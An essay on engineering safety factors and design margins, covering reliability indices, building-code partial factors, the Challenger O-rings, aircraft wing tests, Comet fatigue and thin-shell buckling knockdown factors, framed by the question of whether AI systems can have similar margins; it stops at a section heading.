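# Safety factors and design margins, and whether AI systems can have them

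## What a safety factor is and what it takes for granted

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load it is expected to bear. Engineers apply safety factors to bridges, cranes, pressure vessels and aircraft, and toxicologists use them to set limits on chemical exposure. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 should, by its designer's calculation, bear twice the heaviest load expected in service. The extra strength allows for what the designer does not know, such as how heavy the traffic will become or how good the steel was.

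Builders have added extra strength to their work since antiquity, but numerical safety factors date from the industrial age. In *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson traces the term to an 1858 manual of applied mechanics by W. J. M. Rankine, the earliest use recorded in the Oxford English Dictionary. In the following decade, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Typical values today range from about 1.5 for aircraft, which must carry any surplus weight in flight, to about 4 for pressure vessels.

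### Load, strength, factor and margin

Suppose a hoist lifts sacks on a rope. The load is the demand on the rope, in this case the weight hanging from it, and the strength is the demand at which the rope fails. If the designer plans for a load of 100 kilograms and the rope breaks at 150, the safety factor is the strength divided by the design load, or 150/100 = 1.5. The safety margin is the strength minus the design load, or 150 − 100 = 50 kilograms. Hansson also distinguishes a factor, which multiplies, from a margin, which adds, and gives the minimum distance between aircraft in the air as an example of a margin. "Margin" can also mean any reserve against failure. Aerospace engineers often use it more narrowly for the surplus that remains after a part has met its required factor, so a part with a margin of zero still passes.

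A safety factor, unlike a margin, needs a scale that starts from a true zero. A seal that works at 20 °C and fails at 40 °C has a factor of 2 in Celsius but about 1.5 in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 104. The gap between the two temperatures is physically the same in either unit. The ratio changes because neither scale starts from a true zero, so it doesn't measure anything about the seal. Weight has a true zero, which is one reason safety factors are easy to apply to ropes and beams.

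A safety factor also applies to only one way of failing. A steel part may need one factor against plastic deformation (bending that does not spring back) and another against fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated load. A hoist rope with a factor of 5 against snapping may have almost no margin against chafing on its pulley. At the design stage, both numbers in the ratio are estimates. *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) makes this part of the definition, in which the upper number is the largest burden "not believed to cause damage".

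### What the surplus has to cover

According to Hansson's summary of standard accounts of structural mechanics, a safety factor is meant to compensate for five things: higher loads than the designer foresaw, worse material than the designer foresaw, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. On the hoist, someone might hang up two sacks instead of one, or the rope might come from a poor batch. The strength calculation may leave out the knot, which weakens the rope. Sunlight might rot a new synthetic fibre in a way its maker never suspected, or the designer might have misread a table.

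Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* sorts the five into two kinds. Loads vary from day to day and materials from batch to batch, and an engineer with enough records can describe this variation in probabilities. Wrong theories, undiscovered mechanisms and blunders are genuine uncertainty, for which no such records exist. The distinction comes from decision theory, where a decision is made under "risk" if the decision-maker knows the probabilities, as in roulette, and under "uncertainty" if he doesn't, as in Hansson's example of choosing between two dinner parties.

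The origin of the numbers is easiest to see in toxicology. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive by taking a dose per kilogram of body weight that did no harm to laboratory animals and dividing it by 100. Toxicologists now often explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people, times a factor of 10 for the differences among people. Regulators have used factors as high as 5,000 for substances they believe have severe effects. Such round figures look like conventions. How much safety the division adds depends on how fast the harm falls as the dose falls, and according to the encyclopedia entry, nobody knows this for very low doses.

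Structural factors have a longer record behind them. The American civil engineer T. V. Galambos describes them as the product of past successes and failures and of research on how structures behave. A factor developed this way is based partly on experience, which applies to a new bridge only as far as that bridge resembles the old ones.

*Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, by Clausen and Cantwell, treats safety factors as rules for reaching a conclusion from incomplete data. The rules help engineers decide but don't show whether the decision was right, so a safety factor is not a measurement of safety. According to Clausen and Cantwell, engineers use these rules largely because they are simple and because engineers cannot or will not wait for better data before deciding. A large safety factor can also be a disadvantage. For example, a tree whose trunk has a large reserve of strength withstands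 storms but may lose the competition for light to a slimmer, taller neighbour.

### The reliability index

The ratio of two fixed numbers leaves out how much each quantity varies. To include that variation, we can treat the load L and the strength S as independent random quantities. We assume that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with means μ_L and μ_S and standard deviations σ_L and σ_S, which measure spread around the mean.

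The margin M = S − L is then random too, and the rope breaks whenever M falls below zero. The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal. Its mean is μ_S − μ_L. Its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, is σ_S² + σ_L². The variances add although the quantities subtract, because scatter in either one blurs the gap between them. The number of standard deviations between the mean of M and zero is the reliability index, written β:

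β = (μ_S − μ_L) / √(σ_S² + σ_L²)

The probability of failure is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which any table or spreadsheet supplies:

P(failure) = Φ(−β)

An index of 0 gives a failure probability of 50%, 1 gives 16%, 2 gives 2.3%, 3 gives 0.13%, and 4 gives about three in 100,000.

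If the hoist's load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the rope's strength has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 12, then β = 50/√(225 + 144) = 50/19.2, or about 2.6, and the failure probability is just under 0.5%. At a rougher site, the load on the same rope still averages 100 but has a standard deviation of 30. There β = 50/√(900 + 144) = 50/32.3, or about 1.55, and the failure probability is about 6%. The rope is about thirteen times as likely to break at the rougher site, even though its safety factor, taken as mean strength over mean load, is still 1.5 and its margin is still 50.

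To bring the rougher site back to the old index, the designer would need a mean strength of about 184, a factor of 1.84. The designer could not tell from the factor alone that making the rope more consistent would hardly help. Halving the scatter in strength, from 12 to 6, would lower the failure probability only from about 6% to about 5%, since nearly all of the variance comes from the load.

But the small probabilities depend heavily on the bell curve. Suppose load and strength each follow a lognormal distribution instead, a skewed curve that never goes below zero and has a longer upper tail, with the same means and standard deviations as on the first site. The failure probability rises from about 0.5% to about 0.7%, a difference few engineers would worry about. For a stronger rope, with a mean strength of 200 and the same standard deviation of 12, normal curves give a failure probability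 of about one in ten million, while lognormal curves give about one in 160,000, more than sixty times higher. A test programme of ordinary size could not show which curves are right.

Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's, can also bound the failure probability without assuming any shape for the curves. The probability is at most 1/(1 + β²), which is about 13% for the first rope. The difference between this bound and the earlier 0.5% comes from assuming normality. Elishakoff, an engineer who wrote a book on how safety factors relate to reliability, also discusses estimates of the safety factor that don't depend on the shape of the curves.

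The formula also assumes, just as importantly, that the load doesn't depend on how strong the rope is that day. Suppose a frame has 200 bolts, each of which has a 0.5% chance, independently of the rest, of being too weak for a hammer blow. A blow to a randomly chosen bolt breaks it one time in 200. A saboteur who knows which bolts are weak can break one with the same blow if the frame contains any, and the chance that it does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

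### Factors beside probabilities

Engineers who can compute β may not need the safety factor at all. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* contains a blunt case for dropping it. On this view, the safety factor is really the statistical distribution of strength divided by load, and a single value has no engineering significance beyond marking where that distribution lies. The probability of failure should therefore replace the factor, or at least count as its only rational measure. The two hoists support this view, because a factor of 1.5 went with a failure probability of 0.5% on one site and 6% on the other.

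The first of Hansson's two replies is that there are often too few test data on materials to tell which probability distribution is right, a problem known as distribution arbitrariness. The choice makes little difference in the middle of the curve but, as with the stronger rope above, a very large difference at the extremes, where failures happen. So designers often fall back on a safety factor even for variable loads and materials, which they would in theory like to handle with probabilities.

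Hansson's second reply seems to me the deeper one, and it concerns errors in the calculation itself. A calculation can hardly correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of collapse at one in ten million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis rests on some mistake, and a one in a hundred chance of collapse if it does. The possibility of a mistake then contributes one in 100,000, a hundred times the figure that the analysis produced, so the computed figure barely affects the total. The one in a thousand is itself a guess, and Hansson's point is that nobody has a table of how often such analyses are mistaken in a new kind of structure.

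Hansson illustrates this with a ship. A builder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable vessel, along with a risk analysis estimating that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson holds that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. In principle, a complete probabilistic analysis would include the chance of its own error and would then recommend the lifeboats too. But the engineer would have to estimate that chance by judgement, so she would still be choosing a reserve much as she does when she picks a safety factor.

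Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing the effects of different safety measures. In most applications, however, uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure, and they consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. Safety factors are also only one tool among many. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collect 24 principles from the literature and group them under inherently safe design, safety reserves (which include safety factors), safe fail and procedural safeguards.

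Extra strength protects against an unforeseen cause of failure only if that cause adds to the load on the strengthened part or weakens that part. A rope built for three times its load can still hold when an unsuspected vibration adds to the pull or sunlight destroys a third of its fibres, but its extra strength doesn't help if the hook slips open. "Unknown failure mechanisms" are listed among the things a safety factor covers, but it will not protect against some of them, and there is no way to know beforehand how many.

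### Partial factors in building codes

Modern building codes combine the two approaches. In place of one overall factor they prescribe several partial factors, each attached to one source of variation, and they tie the set to a target value of β. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, work as follows. The designer starts from cautious "characteristic" values. For a material this is typically a strength that 95% of the material exceeds, and for wind or snow it is a load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. The designer then divides the strength by a factor γ_M, multiplies the permanent load G (the weight of the structure itself) by γ_G and the variable load Q (people, furniture, snow) by γ_Q, and checks that

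S_k/γ_M ≥ γ_G·G_k + γ_Q·Q_k

where the subscript k marks the characteristic values. The usual recommended figures are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, and on the material side 1.15 for reinforcing steel and 1.5 for concrete. The more a quantity scatters, the larger its factor. If a steel tie carries 40 units of dead weight and 60 units of crowd, the right-hand side is 54 + 90 = 144, and with γ_M = 1.15 the tie needs a characteristic strength of about 166. Had the whole 100 units been dead weight, 155 would have done.

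The 2002 edition of the basic standard, EN 1990, sets a target of β = 3.8 over a reference period of 50 years for ordinary buildings such as homes and offices, which corresponds to a failure probability of about seven in 100,000. The target is 3.3 for structures whose collapse would have slight consequences, such as farm buildings that people seldom enter, and 4.3 for grandstands and concert halls.

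The standard also gives a shortcut for calculating design values from β. In the normal case, it sets the design strength 0.8β standard deviations below the mean strength and the design load 0.7β standard deviations above the mean load. With β = 3.8, these distances are 3.04 and 2.66 standard deviations. On the first hoist, the design load is 100 + 2.66 × 15, or about 140, so the rope's mean strength must be at least 140 + 3.04 × 12, or about 176. On the rough site, the same steps give about 216. The same target therefore requires an overall factor of about 1.8 for the first hoist and 2.2 for the rough site, an adjustment that a flat factor of 1.5 can't make. The shortcut is approximate, and the formula for β gives about 4.0 for the first rope and 3.6 for the second, compared with the target of 3.8.

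Partial factors do not deal with human error, so seven in 100,000 should not be read as a forecast of how many buildings will fall down. An annex to EN 1990 warns for this reason that β need not indicate the actual frequency of failure. According to the same annex, most of the factors were set mainly by calibration against long building tradition, with statistical evaluation as the alternative. Designers also do not rely on the index alone. Vrouwenvelder observes in *Reliability based structural design* that a Bayesian reliability analysis, which treats ignorance as one more source of probability, should in principle account for every uncertainty, but that practice still adds other concepts such as robustness design. Hansson's uncertainties remain under the newer codes, and engineers either handle them by other means or rely on the past experience built into the factors to cover them implicitly.

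### The Challenger O-rings

People can also divide one number by another after the fact and call the result a safety factor. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its solid-fuel booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rings and in places blown past them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that management had never recommended redesigning the joint or grounding the shuttle until the problem was solved.

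In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman described one of the arguments for flying. On a previous flight, erosion had reached one third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut as deep as its full radius. Officials divided the second depth by the first and asserted "a safety factor of three".

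Feynman answered with the example of a bridge. Its designer may choose beams that can bear three times the expected load, to allow for excess loads and hidden flaws. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge still stands. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was happening that the engineers did not understand. Without that understanding, they could not rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight.

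The mathematical model of the erosion looked like a physical calculation, but it relied on a fitted curve. The modellers assumed that erosion varied as the 0.58 power of the heat because that exponent best fit data on a similar material. The data points differed from the curve by up to a factor of two in either direction so, as Feynman remarked, erosion at twice the predicted depth was reasonable from that cause alone. The gas that had blown past the rings was a more serious problem. It showed that a ring might fail without eroding through, so the depth of erosion was not the right measure of the safety margin.

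He found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines, whose turbine blades cracked, had loosened in a similar way. The original rule required two sample engines to run for twice the certified time without failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a rule of this kind for aircraft engines and counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA came to certify blades for 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, the time at which cracks had appeared. Some then proposed to count only a completely fractured blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had yet failed. The new definition improved the safety factor without any change in the material or the stresses.

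### Six conditions

Ropes and beams mostly satisfy the assumptions behind these calculations, so engineers seldom need to state them. Whether AI systems can have safety margins in a similar sense depends on how far they meet the following six conditions.

1. *A measurable scale.* Load and strength are amounts of the same thing, in a unit that somebody can measure. A crane driver can weigh the crate, and the rope's maker can hang weights on a sample until it snaps.
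2. *Monotone failure.* More load is never safer, so that whatever survives a high load will survive every lower one. A sound shelf that holds 80 kilograms of books will hold 40.
3. *Continuity.* A small change in the load or in the object makes only a small change in the outcome. A plank sags a little further under a slightly heavier walker, whereas a thin rocket shell can buckle all at once because of a shallow dent.
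4. *Known distributions.* Engineers know how load and strength scatter, out to the extremes that cause failures. A steelworks breaks samples from every batch, and a river gauge may hold a century of floods.
5. *A load that does not seek the weakness.* Snow settles on a roof without regard to which rafter has the hidden flaw. An adversary, meaning someone or something that picks the input most likely to cause failure, would start with that rafter.
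6. *A tested object that matches the one in use.* A test on a length of rope cut from the coil holds for the rest of the coil, until a summer in the sun has weakened it.

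## The factor of 1.5 on aircraft wings

An airliner's wing comes closer to meeting the six conditions than most structures do. Engineers can also check its margin directly by bending a full-size wing until it carries 1.5 times the highest load expected in service.

### Limit load and ultimate load

An aircraft's limit load is the highest load it should meet in service, and its ultimate load is the limit load times the safety factor. Section 25.303 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets this factor at 1.5 for large aeroplanes in the United States unless a rule specifies otherwise. Under section 25.305, loads up to the limit load may flex the structure but must not permanently deform it in a harmful way. At ultimate load, the structure may stay bent, but it must hold for at least three seconds. According to SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*, the European rules use the same factor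 and three-second requirement.

Engineers often express the load on a wing as a load factor, which is lift divided by the aircraft's weight and equals 1 in level flight. The usual limit for an airliner's manoeuvres is 2.5, so the ultimate load factor is 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. According to the newspaper The Columbian, the maximum in normal flight is 1.3. A wing can therefore bear nearly three times the maximum load in normal flight, and the limit load regulators chose contributes more to that reserve (2.5/1.3, or about 1.9) than the factor of 1.5 does.

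### Where 1.5 came from

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to sustain about five times his weight. By the 1920s American designers used a single breaking load for each type of aircraft, which they generally assumed was twice the highest load it was likely to meet. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) describes flight tests that undermined this assumption. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up sharply in an Army fighter at 162.5 miles per hour and recorded a load factor of 7.8. The aircraft's design value, at which it might break, was 8.5, so its actual safety factor in that manoeuvre was about 1.1.

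Tests on another fighter in 1930 showed tail loads of about two-thirds of the design values. One report assumed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads should be raised. A second report used the same data but assumed a factor of 1.5 and found the measurements consistent with the existing design loads. The Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads that year and made it a general requirement in March 1934. By then pilots were flying at up to two-thirds of ultimate load without visible harm to the structure, which corresponds to a factor of 1.5. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps's structural specification, later called the number an opinion about what was representative of service flying. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) notes that nobody could have substantiated it statistically at the time.

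The 1.5 rule for tails came before aircraft makers took up the aluminium alloy 24ST in the 1930s. Some engineers believe that the factor comes from this alloy's ratio of breaking strength to yield strength, which is close to 1.5, but the alloy in common use when the rule was written had a ratio of about 1.7.

### How flight records supply the loads

The factor of 1.5 became better justified as engineers learned more about the loads. In the 1930s they began to plot acceleration against airspeed on a V-G diagram and to draw a boundary on it that pilots had to stay within. Onboard recorders traced the same two quantities during ordinary flying, so engineers could compare the boundary with the accelerations and speeds that pilots and weather produced. In Britain, Montagnon used such records in *The case for factors of safety of 1.5 instead of 2.0* (1944) to argue for the lower factor and for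 a boundary closer to what happened in practice.

With enough records, an analyst can count how often aircraft exceed each acceleration per thousand hours and extend the curve to rarer events. Regulators then reduce the evidence to standard cases. For gusts, section 25.341 has the designer calculate what happens when the aircraft flies through a patch of moving air whose speed at a distance s into the patch is

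U(s) = (U_ds/2)·[1 − cos(πs/H)]

The air is still at the edge of the patch (s = 0), reaches its full design speed U_ds at s = H, and is still again at s = 2H. The designer tries lengths H between 30 and 350 feet and must design for the worst of them. Section 25.301 also requires manufacturers to validate their methods of calculating loads by measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

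The protection a factor of 1.5 gives depends on how rare limit load is. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen illustrate this in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* with a deliberately simple model. Loads follow a normal distribution, limit load lies n standard deviations above a mean of zero, and every airframe breaks at exactly ultimate load. The chance that a load breaks the aircraft is then Φ(−1.5n). If n is 3, this is Φ(−4.5), or about three in a million. If n is 2, it is Φ(−3), or about 1.3 in a thousand, which is some 400 times higher with the same factor. Lowering the factor to 1.25 while keeping n at 3 gives about nine in 100,000. These small probabilities, like those for the hoist rope, depend on assuming a normal distribution, so the comparison between them is more useful than the figures themselves.

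### Tests to destruction

In January 1995, Boeing put the second 777 off its assembly line into a rig that applied half a million pounds of force to each wing (Boeing, *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*). The wings broke at 154% of limit load (Boeing, *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*).

The Airbus A380's wings failed in testing just before they reached 150% of limit load. Flight International reported that the test airframe in Toulouse had already carried limit load, once for about 45 minutes while engineers worked the spoilers and ailerons. On 14 February 2006, the date in Aviation Week's *A380 WING TEST WORRISOME*, Airbus raised the load towards 150%. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* gives the breaking point as 145%, which is 3.3% short of the target. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that both wings cracked at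 the same moment between the engines, with the tips more than 24 feet above their resting position. It also suggests that earlier efforts to save weight might have left no margin for error in the test.

Noel Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, told reporters that "the static test of the wing will not be redone" (Flight International). Airbus instead analysed the break and strengthened the wing. On aircraft already built, it planned to add strips to some of the stringers, the stiffeners along the inside of the wing skin. The strips weighed 16 kilograms and their bolts another 14 (Flight International, copied in *A380 modification because of the test results*). On later wings, Airbus planned to machine the extra metal into the parts themselves. Airbus's head of A380 wing engineering told Kingsley-Jones that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had seen the analysis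 and approved the approach. EASA certified the aircraft on 12 December 2006 (AIN, 2007), and the US Federal Aviation Administration validated the certificate the same day (EASA).

The regulators accepted a calculation for the last 3%. That was reasonable because the calculation had predicted the breaking load to within 3%, the damage began in one area, and the repair was small. It would have been much less reasonable if the wing had failed at 110%, because that would have meant the engineers had misunderstood something about the wing.

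Boeing had a similar result with the 777X in September 2019, when the fuselage skin buckled and tore behind the wing at 148% of limit load. The Columbian reported that regulators would likely accept an analysis of the local reinforcement without a new test. The three aircraft broke 2.7% above, 3.3% below and 1.3% below the required strength. These are only three cases, and the breaking point of the 787 wing is unknown because Boeing stopped that test at 150%. But the results are close enough to the requirement to suggest that manufacturers build to 1.5 with almost no extra strength and can predict static strength to within a few percent. If so, nearly all of the factor remains available for loads higher than expected.

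Such loads do occur. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, subjecting its occupants to up to 5g, yet the crew landed it. The wings may have survived partly because the aircraft was carrying little fuel near the end of an ocean crossing. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 hit a gust near Mount Fuji considerably stronger than its design limit and broke up.

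### The Comet

Zipay and his colleagues hold that the factor covers only loads above limit load, the extra bending they cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analyst assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials or faulty manufacture, each of which needs its own controls. They also do not accept that a factor of 2 makes testing unnecessary. Earlier engineers claimed that the factor of 1.5 covered more. When an Air Corps official considered lowering it in 1939, the argument that dissuaded him included fatigue and inaccurate stress analysis among the uncertainties that justified it. Fifteen years later, the de Havilland Comet showed that a static margin does little to prevent fatigue failure.

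The Comet, the first jet airliner, flew so high that its cabin needed pressurising, which stretched the fuselage on every flight. De Havilland designed the cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested part of it to twice the working pressure. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, and on 8 April another broke up near Naples after about 900. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a third Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin. The skin split at the corner of an opening after 3,057 pressurisations, including those on the aircraft's earlier flights.

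The cause was metal fatigue. Stress concentrates at the corner of a window, and in the Comet it reached about 70% of the metal's breaking strength there on an ordinary flight. A single overload does little harm, because the metal at the corner yields slightly and the surrounding metal takes up the load. The cabin can therefore pass a static test with a large margin. But over thousands of flights, a crack starts at the same corner.

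De Havilland had also run a fatigue test, in 1953, and the cabin section had lasted about 18,000 cycles, about 14 times as many as the Comet that broke up near Elba. But the same section had already been through static tests at up to twice working pressure, which had stretched the metal at the window corners beyond its yield point. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and left the stretched spots in compression. Each later cycle had to overcome this compression before it could put the corners in tension, so cracks took much longer to form. The Comets in airline service had never been to twice working pressure, so they lacked this protection.

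### Inspection instead of a larger factor

Strengthening the whole structure would reduce fatigue, but inefficiently. As a rough rule for aluminium structures, the number of cycles to failure falls with the fourth or fifth power of the stress. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 would cut stresses by a quarter and so lengthen fatigue life by a factor of (4/3)⁴ to (4/3)⁵, or about 3 to 4, but cracks would still form eventually. The fatigue lives of nominally identical parts can differ by as much. The structure would also weigh 19% more, according to a formula that Zipay and colleagues take from aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight rises as the 0.604 power of the factor.

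Designers first tried a "safe life", in which the operator retires a part before fatigue can weaken it too far. A lecture from TU Delft (2018) notes that this causes problems when operators want to keep their aircraft longer. Operators may also change how they fly an aircraft. According to AFGROW, a handbook on damage-tolerant design, US Air Force crews began flying the B-47 bomber on training missions below 1,000 feet, where turbulence loaded it more heavily, and refuelling added more load.

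Since 1978, section 25.571 has instead required damage tolerance for most of a large aeroplane's main structure. The designer assumes cracks will form and must show that inspectors will find them in time. Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size an inspector can see to the size at which the part can no longer carry roughly limit load. With an inspection every 4,000 flights, inspectors have at least two chances to find it. If each inspection independently misses one such crack in ten, both will miss it one time in a hundred. The inspections limit how long a wing with an undiscovered crack can fly with a factor close to 1 instead of 1.5.

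Manufacturers still run fatigue tests, now on an airframe kept for the purpose. Boeing put a second 777 through 120,000 simulated flights, equal to 60 years of service (Boeing, 1997). Inspectors still find damage that the tests did not produce. After cracks turned up in the outer rear spars of A380 wings, EASA cut the age for first inspection from 15 years to 12.5 and then to 11.5 (EASA, 2024). In a statement quoted by Airlinerwatch (2023), the agency linked the severity of the damage to the time an aircraft had spent parked in harsh conditions, which a count of flights does not measure. For some parts, larger factors do have a place, and the US rules for small aeroplanes require special factors for parts likely to deteriorate before normal replacement (eCFR).

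### Verdict on the six conditions

Engineers can measure the force on a wing, and multiples of limit load give them a common scale for different aircraft. A sound wing that has held 150% of limit load will hold a single load of 120%. Over a history of loads, however, a higher load does not always bring failure closer, as the overpressurised Comet cabin showed. Small changes usually have small enough effects for engineers to calculate what adding a few strips to a stringer will do, although the 777X's skin gave way suddenly. Decades of flight records show what loads to expect, but they are less reliable at the extremes. Turbulence is no more likely to strike an aircraft with a weak spar than one with a sound spar. A newly delivered wing closely matches the tested one, but the match gets worse with age, and airlines have to keep finding and repairing cracks to restore it.

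## Margins against sudden buckling in thin rocket shells

A slender or thin-walled structure buckles, or changes shape, when the compression on it gets too high. A wing bends visibly long before it breaks, but a thin metal cylinder with a weight on its end stays almost straight and then crumples in a fraction of a second. Rocket tanks and booster casings are thin cylinders like this.

A margin can protect against sudden failure, because it only has to keep the load below the strength. Ropes also snap all at once, and safety factors work well for them. The same reasoning applies to AI systems whose abilities may jump. But the designer needs some idea of what the strength is, and this was difficult for thin cylinders because the best available theory predicted strengths several times too high.

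### Why a thin cylinder collapses at once

An empty drinks can can often hold an adult who steps onto it carefully, but a light tap on its side will then make it collapse. The wall's resistance to squashing is proportional to its thickness, while its resistance to bending is proportional to the cube of its thickness, so a very thin wall bends easily. Its curvature keeps it from folding, because a dent in a curved wall has to stretch or squeeze the surrounding metal. Once a dent is deep enough to turn the curve inside out, it takes less and less force to deepen, and since the person's weight stays the same, the collapse continues.

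A plain cylinder under end load collapses when it buckles, according to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), the latest edition of the design guide known as SP-8007. A flat plate, by contrast, bulges gradually and can carry more load after it has buckled.

Lorenz in 1911 and Timoshenko in 1914 independently derived the load at which a perfect cylinder buckles, as *The buckling load of cylindrical shells under axial compression depends on the cross-section curvature* (2022) recounts. For a cylinder of radius R and wall thickness t, the stress (force per unit area) at that load is

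σ = E·t / (R·√(3(1 − ν²))) ≈ 0.605·E·t/R

where E is the stiffness of the metal and ν, about 0.3 for most metals, measures how much it bulges sideways when squeezed. An aluminium shell with E = 70 GPa and a radius 1,000 times its wall thickness should buckle at about 42 MPa. This is far below the stress at which rocket-grade aluminium alloys yield, so the shell folds while the metal itself is still sound.

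In the late 1920s aircraft designers began to use thin load-bearing shells, and engineers crushed sample cylinders to check the theory. Some buckled at only 10% of the predicted load. The results varied widely, even among nominally identical cylinders tested by the same researcher.

### Koiter and imperfections of shape

Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien found the first part of the explanation when they showed that a cylinder can rest in a buckled shape at loads well below the classical value. At those loads, a straight cylinder is stable against small disturbances, but a larger disturbance can make it buckle. In 1950, Donnell and Wan added unevenness in the wall to the calculation and found that it acted as such a disturbance, lowering the peak load the cylinder could reach.

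The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter had already worked out a general theory in his doctoral thesis of 1945, though few engineers took it up until the early 1960s. Let λ be the actual buckling load as a fraction of the classical one, and let δ be the height of small ripples in the wall. For ring-shaped ripples whose spacing matches the cylinder's own buckling pattern, Koiter's theory gives, with ν = 0.3,

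(1 − λ)² ≈ 2.48·(δ/t)·λ

Ripples one hundredth as high as the wall is thick lower the buckling load by about 15%, and ripples one tenth as high lower it by about 39%. In a tank wall one millimetre thick, the smaller ripples are a hundredth of a millimetre high. For very small ripples, the loss of strength is roughly proportional to the square root of their height, so halving their height removes only about 30% of the loss. No practical manufacturing tolerance restores the strength that classical theory predicts for a perfect shell.

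Real imperfections seldom have this worst-case shape, but they are often much larger. In *The NASA Monographs on Shell Stability Design Recommendations*, Nemeth and Starnes (1998) report that imperfections about as deep as the wall is thick reduce the buckling load by around 60%. Other causes matter less. Bending near the supported ends can reduce the buckling load of a plain cylinder by 10% to 20%, and NASA cites a study in which slightly uneven loading reduced it by 3% to 5%.

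A dent's depth alone is also not enough to tell how harmful it is. In *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, Yang and Schneider (2026) simulated a cylinder with a single smooth dent and varied the dent's depth and width. They compressed the cylinder to half the shortening at which a perfect one would buckle. With a dent one wall-thickness deep, it buckled only if the dent's width parameter was between 0.82 and 0.99 times half the wavelength of the classical buckling pattern. At some widths, a slight change in width made the buckling threshold jump because a different instability occurred first. This is a numerical result for one family of dents, but it shows that an inspector who ranks shells by the depth of their deepest dent may rank them wrongly.

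### The knockdown factor

Designers could not wait for a full theory. From the mid-1930s to the late 1950s, most buckling experiments were meant to supply design data rather than to explain the phenomenon. In the 1960s NASA turned the results into a correction that engineers call a knockdown factor, by which the designer multiplies the classical stress. For plain cylinders under end load, the factor in SP-8007 is

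γ = 1 − 0.901·(1 − e^(−√(R/t)/16))

for values of R/t below 1,500. At R/t = 1,000, the square root is 31.6, and dividing it by 16 gives 1.98. Since e^(−1.98) is about 0.14, γ = 1 − 0.901 × 0.86, or about 0.22. The aluminium shell that should hold 42 MPa in theory therefore gets a design strength of about 9.5 MPa.

The factor γ is smaller for thinner shells. With twice the wall thickness (R/t = 500), the theoretical stress would be about 85 MPa and γ about 0.32, giving a design strength of 27 MPa. Halving that thickness halves the weight but cuts the total load the designer may count on to about a sixth.

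The knockdown factor corrects the estimate of strength, and designers apply the ordinary safety factor in addition to it. With a safety factor of 1.4, which is common for spacecraft, the highest stress expected in service could be no more than about 6.8 MPa, less than a sixth of the classical value. NASA tells designers not to apply the safety factor to loads that help the shell resist buckling. Internal pressure, for example, usually pushes dents outward and stiffens the cylinder, so multiplying it by 1.4 would assume support the shell may not have.

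The curve for γ is a lower bound on test results. Most of the data came from about 200 cylinders crushed by end loads and 145 broken in bending between 1928 and 1960. The cylinders were made of materials such as steel, aluminium and Mylar, with radius-to-thickness ratios from about 80 to 4,150. NASA calls the curve a good lower bound for "most" of the data, so it isn't a guaranteed minimum. Even if all 200 compressed cylinders had held more than the curve predicts, up to 1.5% of similar cylinders could still fall below it, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.985²⁰⁰ is just under 5%). The bound also depends on which tests the engineers include. For cylinders with closely spaced stiffening ribs, the 1968 edition suggested a factor of 0.75, but most designers have preferred 0.65, which corresponds to the lowest result in a wider review of tests.

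### The Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor Project

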